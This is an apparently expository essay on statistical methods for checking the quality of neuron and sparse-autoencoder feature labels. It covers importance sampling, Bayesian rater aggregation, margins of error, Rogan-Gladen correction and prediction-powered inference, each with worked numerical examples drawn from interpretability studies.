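People can judge a label properly only if they see some inputs that fit it, but a random sample may contain none if the concept is rare. Zhang and Wang describe the same problem for automated yes-or-no tests.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a cheaper way to test neuron labels with paid online raters. For neurons in two image models, they measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all the images in a large collection. Having three people judge every image would cost about $600 per label.

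The correlation is an average, which is why a sample can replace the full collection:

ρ = average over all images of A(x) × C(x)

A(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and C(x) is whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A computer can calculate A for every image, but raters have to judge C. The images where A × C is furthest from 0 affect the average product most.

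Importance sampling shows raters these images more often, then corrects for having done so. The procedure has four steps:

1. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, gives a rough guess of C for every image.
2. A program draws images with a probability roughly proportional to the size of A multiplied by that guess. A small constant gives every image some chance of selection.
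3. Raters say whether the concept is present in each selected image.
4. Each answer is multiplied by p/q, where p is the image's probability in a uniform draw and q is the probability the program used.

The last step prevents the choice of images from biasing the result. Suppose a team wants to know what share of 10,000 texts fit a label, and a cheap model flags 100 of them as likely to fit. Raters judge 50 flagged texts and 50 others. Each flagged text is 50 times as likely to be judged as it would be in a uniform sample of 100, so its rating gets a weight of 0.02. Each unflagged text is about half as likely to be judged, so its rating gets a weight of 1.98. If 40 of the 50 flagged texts judged fit the label and none of the others do, the estimated share is 40 × 0.02 / 100, or 0.8%. At that share, a uniform sample of 100 texts would have a 45% chance of containing no fitting text.

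In the preprint, importance sampling matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one thirtieth of the images, both in a simulation with known answers and in a small study with real raters. The later version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations*, published at CVPR 2026, reports a smaller saving of about 13 times, which is the figure to use.

The method needs a model that takes little compute to run and can predict the concept reasonably well. Without one, researchers can sample images based on the neuron's activation alone. This did worse than using SigLIP's predictions but much better than uniform sampling.

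### When two raters disagree

With importance sampling, some rating mistakes have a very large effect on the estimate. In the example above, one wrong "yes" about an unflagged text counts as much as 99 correct answers about flagged ones. If raters make mistakes 13% of the time, they will wrongly accept six or seven of the 50 unflagged texts, and the estimate will rise from 0.8% to about 14%.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% in their small study, in which nine raters judged each of 300 images for each of five neurons. They chose neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, so the error rate for subtler labels could easily be higher.

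To limit the damage, the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with an initial estimate that the concept is present. Let π be this initial probability (the prior), η the error rate, m the number of raters and k the number who say yes. If raters make mistakes independently, the probability of a particular set of answers is

L₁ = (1 − η)ᵏ × ηᵐ⁻ᵏ if the concept is present

L₀ = ηᵏ × (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ if it is absent

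The probability that the concept is present, given the answers, is then

L₁π / (L₁π + L₀(1 − π))

When one of two raters says yes and the other says no, L₁ is 0.87 × 0.13 and L₀ is 0.13 × 0.87, so both equal 0.113. They cancel out, leaving π, the estimate the researchers started with. Two raters who disagree therefore provide no information about the image, whatever their error rate.

The table compares this method with averaging and majority voting for two raters and an error rate of 13%. In Oikarinen and colleagues' version of majority voting, a tie counts as a no.

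| Answers | Average | Majority vote | Bayes, prior of 1% | Bayes, prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.17 |
| One yes, one no | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Both yes | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.998 |

With a prior of 1%, a concept is still more likely to be absent than present after two yes answers. Images without a rare concept are so numerous that two mistaken yes answers are more common than two correct ones.

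The preprint tested a fixed prior of 1% and a prior taken from SigLIP's prediction for each image. The SigLIP prior gave the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings, while the fixed prior did about as well as majority voting. Most of the reduction therefore comes from adding a model's prediction to the human ratings, using Bayes' rule to combine them. The CVPR version reports a reduction of about three times, or about 40 times when combined with importance sampling.

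A SigLIP prior also makes the result less independent of the model, because SigLIP's prediction decides the outcome whenever two raters disagree. That's a problem if the study is comparing labelling methods and one of them uses SigLIP, as the best-performing method in this study did. That method also came first with the fixed prior, so the SigLIP prior can't explain its lead. But for one of the two image models, the second and third places changed. A method that used a language model came second with the fixed prior, and one based on CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP, came second with the SigLIP prior.

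The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If many people confuse the same two kinds of lizard, two matching answers are much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### What the cheaper ratings paid for

The preprint's main study cost $720. The researchers tested labels from five methods for 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of the two models, 1,000 labels in total. For each label, they had two people rate each of 90 images. They paid $0.06 for every 15 images, or $0.004 per answer, so each label cost $0.72 to check.

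Ordinary methods would cost an estimated $108,000 to reach the same accuracy, 150 times the $720 cost of the cheaper method, but nobody ran the $108,000 study. If the later estimate of a 40-fold saving applied to the same $720, ordinary methods would cost about $29,000.

In the small study, estimates made with a budget of this size still differed from the true correlation by 16% on average with the fixed prior and 12% with SigLIP's guesses. A true correlation of 0.20 would typically be estimated as 0.17 or 0.23. This is accurate enough to compare the average quality of five methods, but too rough to distinguish two labels of nearly equal quality.

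These methods make each label cheaper to check, but researchers still have to choose which neurons to check. Oikarinen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so their averages apply to the layers they sampled. They studied late layers of two image models and acknowledge that other layers might favour different methods.

The study also shows that expensive labels can be worse than cheap ones. One of the methods, MAIA, uses a language model agent that runs its own experiments, such as editing images to see how a neuron responds. Its labels for 100 neurons cost $65 for one model and $116 for the other, about as much per neuron as the human check. MAIA ranked last of the five methods on the first model and third on the second. The researchers suggest that the methods using language models did poorly because they focused on the strongest activations and wrote labels that were too specific.

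### Training a model to write labels

Researchers can also train a language model to label a feature from its direction, without examples of text that activates it, as He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *SAEExplainer*. Their method adds the direction to the model's activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, and the model then writes a description of the feature.

The model first learns from existing Neuronpedia labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each feature in a second set, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the good example, and a lower-scoring candidate becomes the bad one. Training then makes the model more likely to write labels like the good one. The researchers do this twice.

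Three human annotators each judged labels for 50 features. For each label, they saw two texts with similar meanings and had to pick the one that strongly activated the feature. The other text didn't activate it at all. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average.

| Source of the labels | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |
| Neuronpedia, with Claude | 40.7 |
| Neuronpedia, with GPT | 37.3 |
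| Activation Oracles, an earlier trained model | 31.7 |
| Neuronpedia, default labels | 31.0 |

The default labels, which are the ones most users see, helped people only slightly. SAEExplainer did much better than the default labels, but its lead over Claude was three features out of 50, which could easily be chance. The test exposes broad labels better than most tests do because the wrong answer resembles the right one, but it doesn't include weak activations.

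The training may also produce labels that are too narrow, because it rewards a label for the single strongest activation its texts produce. A label can score well by naming one reliable trigger and omitting everything else the feature responds to. He et al. noticed a related trade-off when they increased the number of candidates from two to ten. The labels became better at producing texts that activated the feature but worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output.

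SAEExplainer improves the quality of labels, but the researchers don't claim that it reduces cost, and they list the additional computing time as a limitation. For the smaller models they studied, the training times they report total about 9 to 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor, mostly spent preparing the candidate labels. After training, each new label needs only a short prompt, but there may be few features left to label. Training used 15,000 of the 16,384 features in one dictionary. Labelling that entire dictionary with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $56 at EleutherAI's 2024 estimate, so there was little money to save. The method might save money overall for a much larger dictionary, or if one trained model could label many dictionaries, but the researchers trained a separate model for each.

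### Labels from descriptions of activations

A natural language autoencoder is a model that learns to describe a network's activations in ordinary sentences. Neuronpedia has used one to label features by giving it each feature's direction instead of a list of examples, which requires far less input. This use is speculative because the model learned to describe whole activations, and a feature's direction is only one component of an activation.

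In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher took the five strongest examples for each feature, had a natural language autoencoder describe the network's activations on each one, and asked Claude to write a label from the five descriptions. This adds a step to the usual procedure, so it wouldn't lower the cost, but it might have found patterns that are hard to see in the text itself.

The researcher compared these labels with ordinary ones for 40 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B. The new labels did no better than chance on detection and fuzzing, and the researcher judged the method a failure. But the ordinary labels did equally badly, so the test can't show whether the new method is better or worse.

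The choice of examples may partly explain this. The labels came from the five strongest examples, and the test used the next ten. In one case, the strongest examples were about selling goods on a particular website, while weaker ones included a note about a software bug and an article about a bandit.

### Reusing existing annotations

Some collections of images and texts already have labels that people wrote for another purpose. If a feature fires on nearly all the images marked "striped belly" and few other images, researchers can label it "striped belly" without paying anyone to examine the feature.

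Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to annotated concepts in dictionaries trained on two image models. They used a collection of bird photographs with detailed annotations and another of everyday scenes. For each annotated concept, a program found the feature whose activity predicted the concept with the highest F1 score.

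A dictionary often splits one concept across several features, so the researchers also allowed small groups:

1. The program picks the feature that best matches the images with the concept.
2. It sets aside the images on which that feature fires.
3. It picks the feature that best matches the remaining images with the concept.
4. It stops after three features, or earlier if adding another no longer improves the group's F1. The group counts as active if any of its features fires.

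Klotz and colleagues found that groups of features matched concept annotations better than single features did in every type of dictionary they tested. For example, suppose a concept appears in ten images. One feature fires on six of them, another fires on three of the other four, and neither fires anywhere else. The first feature alone has an F1 of 0.75, and the pair has an F1 of 0.95.

Some matches will be coincidences, which are more likely with a larger dictionary, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. A match can also be misleading if two things often appear together, as when a feature for water matches the concept of webbed feet. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one respect, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on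 or off as expected.

The two tests sometimes disagreed. In one type of dictionary trained on the bird photographs, matches improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the better-matching features in the larger dictionaries apparently did not represent the concept itself.

Matching features to annotations needs no new raters, although people did have to check the edited images. The method works only for concepts that someone has already annotated, and its labels are only as precise as those annotations. The edited bird pictures covered 45 attributes, with at most three features for each, so they could label at most 135 of the 4,096 features in the largest dictionary, or about 3%. Those features are also not a random sample, because they respond to attributes that people who describe birds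 thought worth recording.

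## Estimating label quality for the whole dictionary from a few checked features

Suppose a team draws 100 features at random from a dictionary of 131,072, and raters accept 70 of the labels. The best estimate for the whole dictionary is then also 70%, but another random draw would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of good labels in the sample and n is the number of features checked. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, the range from p minus the margin to p plus the margin would contain the true share about 95% of the time.

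| Features checked | Margin at 70% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 points | 54% to 86% |
| 100 | 9 points | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 65.5% to 74.5% |
| 1,600 | 2.2 points | 67.8% to 72.2% |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many features. A sample of 100 is enough to tell a dictionary with mostly good labels from one with mostly bad labels, but it is too small to tell 70% good labels from 75%.

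Having more people rate the same features can reduce rating errors, but not the uncertainty that comes from checking only a small sample. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated images illustrating 100 random features, without knowing which method had generated the images. If about 70% of features were good, an estimate from a sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if the raters made no mistakes.

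### No failures in 30

When every label in the sample is good, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that 30 random features all have good labels is (1 − r)³⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.095. So if all 30 labels are good, the failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

| Features checked, all good | Failure rate still possible | Bad labels in a dictionary of 131,072 |
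|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 12,450 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 390 |

Dividing 3 by the number of features checked gives nearly the same limits.

### The size of the dictionary and the rare features in it

The size of the dictionary barely affects the margin of error for a random sample. If 70% of labels are good, each random draw has a 70% chance of finding a good one, however many labels there are. The margin formula therefore leaves out dictionary size. A more exact version multiplies the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of features in the dictionary and n is the number checked. With 100 features checked, the margin is 8.8 points for a dictionary of 2,048 features and 9.0 points for one of 131,072 or 34 million. Size matters much more for a hand-picked subset, where the same small correlation between being labelled and being good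 causes a larger error in a larger dictionary.

A random sample is much less informative about rare kinds of feature. Suppose 20 of the 131,072 features respond to deception. A sample of 400 has only a 6% chance of including any of them, and the team would have to check about 18,200 features to have a 95% chance. All 20 labels could be wrong without noticeably changing the dictionary's average.

Anyone who cares about deception features therefore needs a separate sample of them. A team could list every feature that fires more often on texts about deception than on other texts, then draw at random from that list. Searching the labels instead would miss any deception feature that has the wrong label. If the list has 300 features and the team checks 100 of them and finds 70% of the labels correct, the margin of error is about 7 points. This is smaller than usual for a sample of 100 because the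 team has checked a third of the list.

### Sampling frequent and rare features separately

In stratified sampling, a team divides the dictionary into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Activation frequency is a convenient basis because a computer can count how often every feature fires. To estimate the average for the dictionary, the team weights each group by its share of the features:

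estimate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

margin = 1.96 × √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Each W is a group's share of the dictionary, and each p is the share of good labels among the n features checked in that group. Here is an invented example.

| Group | Share of dictionary | Features checked | Good labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% | 100 | 90 | 6 points |
| Rare | 90% | 100 | 60 | 10 points |

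Weighting each group's result by its share of the dictionary gives an estimate of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%, with a margin of about 9 points. Without weights, the team would report 150 good labels out of 200, or 75%. That is too high because frequent features make up half the sample but only a tenth of the dictionary.

A simple random sample of 200 features would have given a smaller margin for the average, 6.7 points, but it would have included only about 20 frequent features. Stratifying in proportion to the dictionary, with 20 frequent and 180 rare features, would have given a margin of 6.6 points. The main reason to stratify by frequency is to get a usable estimate for each group. Stratification substantially narrows the overall margin only if the groups differ a lot in label quality.

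### Correcting for raters' mistakes

These margins reflect only random sampling error, and they assume that the rater judges every label correctly. A rater who sees only texts that activate a feature will often accept a label that is too broad, and checking more features won't fix that.

If a team knows how often its raters make mistakes, it can correct the total with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Sensitivity is the share of good labels that raters accept, and specificity is the share of bad labels that they reject. Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.80, and that 200 of 300 labels are good. Raters accept 190 of the good labels and 20 of the 100 bad ones, so the observed share is 210 out of 300, or 70%. The formula works backwards from this figure:

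true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%

The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. With the same raters, it can be much larger.

| Share of labels that raters accept | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% |
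| 90% | 93% |

Mistakes in checking make the observed share of good labels too high when most labels are bad, because there are many bad labels to accept by mistake, and too low when nearly all are good, because most mistakes are then rejections of good labels.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the team needs some reference labels whose quality it has already settled by a more thorough method, such as testing them on every token of a large text. This adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share θ as

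[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed share among n features, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good reference labels, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. With 100 features and 50 reference labels of each kind, the margin in the example grows from 9 points to 14. Even if the team knew the error rates exactly, the margin would be 12 points.

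Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide the reference labels between good and bad ones to keep the margin small. For the raters above, their approximate rule is to include 46 bad labels in every 100 reference labels if raters accept 70% of the dictionary's labels, and 82 if they accept 30%.

The correction is unreliable when raters are barely better than chance, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. For example, if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed share moves the corrected share by ten percentage points.

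The formula can also give impossible rates when specificity is estimated from too few bad reference labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct a language model's judgments of whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate used only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at 0 and 1. They also add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each set of reference labels, which makes the interval more accurate for small samples.

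The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes at the same rate on the reference labels as on the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption and applies a sensitivity of 0.871, measured on 70 examples, and a specificity of 0.968, measured on 94, to 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers. The assumption could easily fail for feature labels. If the bad reference labels had been written for other features, raters would reject nearly all of them, and the measured specificity would be far too high for labels that are only slightly too broad.

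### Adding the automated scores

A team usually has automated scores for far more features than people can check. Averaging the scores gives a precise figure that may be systematically too high or too low. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to use a small set of human verdicts to correct such an average:

estimate = automated average over all features + average of (human − automated) on the checked features

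The second term measures how far the automated scores are from people's verdicts on the checked features. Because those features are a random sample, this difference estimates the error in the first term.

Suppose a language model passes 80% of all the labels in a dictionary. People then check 100 random features, with these results.

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 66 | 14 | 80 |
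| Model fails | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the human score minus the automated score is −1 for the 14 features that only the model passed, +1 for the 2 that only people passed, and 0 for the other 84. The average difference is −0.12, so the estimate is 80% − 12% = 68%.

These differences have a variance of 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456, which gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.1456/100), or 7.5 points. The human verdicts alone would also give 68%, but with a margin of about 9 points. To get a 7.5-point margin from human verdicts alone, the team would have to check about 150 features.

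The method does better because it can correct for some of the chance variation in which features are sampled. If the random sample had happened to include 85 features that the model passed instead of 80, it would probably also have included more good labels than usual. With the same disagreements between the model and people, people would have accepted 73 of the 100 labels. An estimate from the human verdicts alone would have risen to 73%, but the combined estimate would have stayed at 68%.

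Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on several scientific datasets, including one of more than a million galaxy images. To show that more than 20% of the galaxies had spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. Intervals calculated from the model's predictions alone did not contain the true share.

The team doesn't have to run the automated test on the whole dictionary. If it scores a separate random sample of N features, the margin becomes

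1.96 × √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the automated scores/N)

In the example, scoring 5,000 features gives a margin of 7.6 points, almost the same as scoring all 131,072. Based on estimates by Paulo and colleagues, scoring 5,000 labels by fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $34.

### When automated scores help

If the automated scores are poor, adding them can make the estimate worse. A model that passed 80% of labels without regard to their quality would raise the margin in the example from 9 points to 12. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the automated scores a weight λ:

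estimate = human average on the checked features + λ × (automated average over all features − automated average on the checked features)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automated scores are biased, and that with a good choice of λ its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from the human verdicts alone. In practice, a team has to estimate the best λ from the checked features, which can introduce a small bias.

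In the example, people accepted 82.5% of the labels that the model passed and 10% of those it failed. When the model has scored the whole dictionary, the best λ is the difference between these two rates, 0.725. With this λ, the margin falls to 7.2 points.

The Rogan-Gladen formula is another way to correct the model's verdicts. People accepted 68 labels, and the model passed 66 of them, so its sensitivity is 0.97. It rejected 18 of the 32 labels that people rejected, so its specificity is 0.56. All the methods give an estimate of 68% here, but with different margins of error. The estimates match because the model passed the same share of labels in the sample as in the dictionary.

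| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction of the model's verdicts | 11.5 points |
| Human verdicts alone | 9.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 7.2 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples, and found the same in simulations. Lee and colleagues show that applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to a model's verdicts can be worse than using human verdicts alone. If the true share is 70% and the model's sensitivity equals its specificity, both must be at least about 0.87 for the correction to be better. None of the seven models they tested on a benchmark of human preferences was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

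With the best λ and plenty of automated scores, n human checks are about as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) human checks alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and automated verdicts. If ρ were close to the rank correlations that Paulo and colleagues found, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.32 for embedding scores, 100 human checks would be as informative as about 190 with fuzzing scores, but only about 110 with embedding scores. Even a fairly good scorer would therefore reduce the number of human checks needed by only about half.

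Prediction-powered inference assumes the human verdicts are correct. If the raters have the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 from the earlier example, the team can use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct its 68% estimate to 64%. This correction widens the margin of error from 7.5 to at least 10 points.

The method also requires an automated scorer that the team didn't adjust using the checked features. If the team chose the pass mark that best matched people's judgments on those 100 features, the scorer will appear more accurate than it is. The team could use some checked features to adjust the scorer and the rest to correct for its errors, but that leaves fewer for each purpose. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that uses all the checked examples for both purposes and reports that it gives more precise results than splitting them.

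### Checked features that nobody drew at random

The correction can fail if the checked features are not a random sample, because the scorer's average error on them may differ from its average error on the rest. Suppose the true share of good labels is 68%, but the team checks 100 features that looked clear, and people accept 90 of the labels. The scorer passes 4 of the 10 bad labels and fails 3 of the 90 good ones, so it passes 91 in total. The average difference between people's judgments and the scorer's is then −0.01, which gives an estimate of 79% with a margin of about 5 points. The resulting range of 74% to 84% excludes the true share, yet it is narrower than the range from the random sample.

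Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen formula can still work. It uses the scorer's error rates on good and bad labels separately, so it doesn't matter that the checked features have too many good labels. Here it gives 71%, but with a margin of about 16 points, because the specificity is estimated from only ten bad labels. The formula also requires the scorer to have the same error rates on the chosen features as on the others. I doubt this is true of features chosen for their clarity, since a wrong label is probably easier to spot on a clear feature.

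Features can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the team knows those chances. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the checked examples in that case, much as researchers do after importance sampling of inputs. A team that stratified by frequency can therefore weight each difference the same way it weights the human verdicts.

### From 767 units to 70 million

Researchers studying vision models have used a human-tested sample to justify automated scores for a much larger set. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested 767 units, such as single neurons, from nine models. More than 1,900 online participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They gave over 130,000 answers. A unit's interpretability score is the share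 of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. The program compares each new image with the two sets of examples and calculates the probability of choosing correctly. The machine score is the average probability over 20 such tasks. The researchers set its one adjustable parameter using 5% of the human-tested units.

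The machine scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. The researchers estimate that even a perfect method would reach only about 0.82, because each human score comes from about 30 answers and so contains some noise. When scores were averaged over each model, the correlation was 0.98.

The researchers also tested the score on new units. In each of two models, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the researchers made their predictions before collecting the answers. However, extreme units are easier to rank than typical ones.

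They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and models that classified images better tended to score lower.

The evidence for the machine score comes from nine of the 835 models. Zimmermann and colleagues did not correct each model's average with a human sample from that model, as prediction-powered inference would. If the similarity program overrates the units of an unfamiliar design, the average for that design will be too high by an unknown amount. Because the averages span only 11 points, an error of a few points could considerably change a model's rank.

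The human-tested units were sampled randomly but not uniformly, because later layers usually contain more units. That is sensible for comparing models, but the 767 scores would need to be weighted by layer to estimate the average over all units. The scores measure whether a unit's strongest examples share a visible pattern, not whether a label is accurate. A team could use the same approach for labels by having people check a random sample from the dictionary it wants to describe.

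### Knockoffs and false discoveries

A related problem is that someone who searches thousands of features for ones associated with a topic will find many by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of these chance findings among the features selected. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a technique called knockoffs to keep this rate below 10%.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other features, but it contains no extra information about the outcome. The procedure has four steps:

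1. The researcher records the activations of a set of features on texts with known outcomes, in this case 4,096 sentences from positive and negative film reviews.
2. A program creates a knockoff for each feature.
3. A statistical model predicts the outcome from the features and knockoffs together. Each feature's score W is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
4. The program selects the features with W above a threshold t.

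A feature with no real association is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with W below −t therefore indicates how many of those above t got there by chance. The program picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar started with a dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The procedure selected 129 of them, so at most 11 features had a W below −t.

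The test checks whether a feature helps to predict a review's sentiment when the other features are already known. It doesn't use labels, so it can't show whether any label is right. A feature accurately labelled "currency symbols" would probably fail, while one that responds to praise could pass even if it were labelled "weather".

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim goes too far, because a feature that the procedure rejects may represent something unrelated to sentiment, duplicate another feature, or have an association too weak to detect. The 25% also doesn't apply to the whole dictionary, because the 512 features were the most active ones. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this choice may have excluded rare but important features.

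The 10% limit is an average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false discoveries. The limit also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although sparse autoencoder features are usually zero most of the time and never negative.

For labels, the equivalent of the false discovery rate is the share of automatically approved labels that are wrong. People can estimate this directly by checking a random sample of labels. In the earlier example, they rejected 14 of the 80 labels that the model had approved, so about 17.5% of all the labels it approves are probably wrong, with a margin of error of about 8 points.
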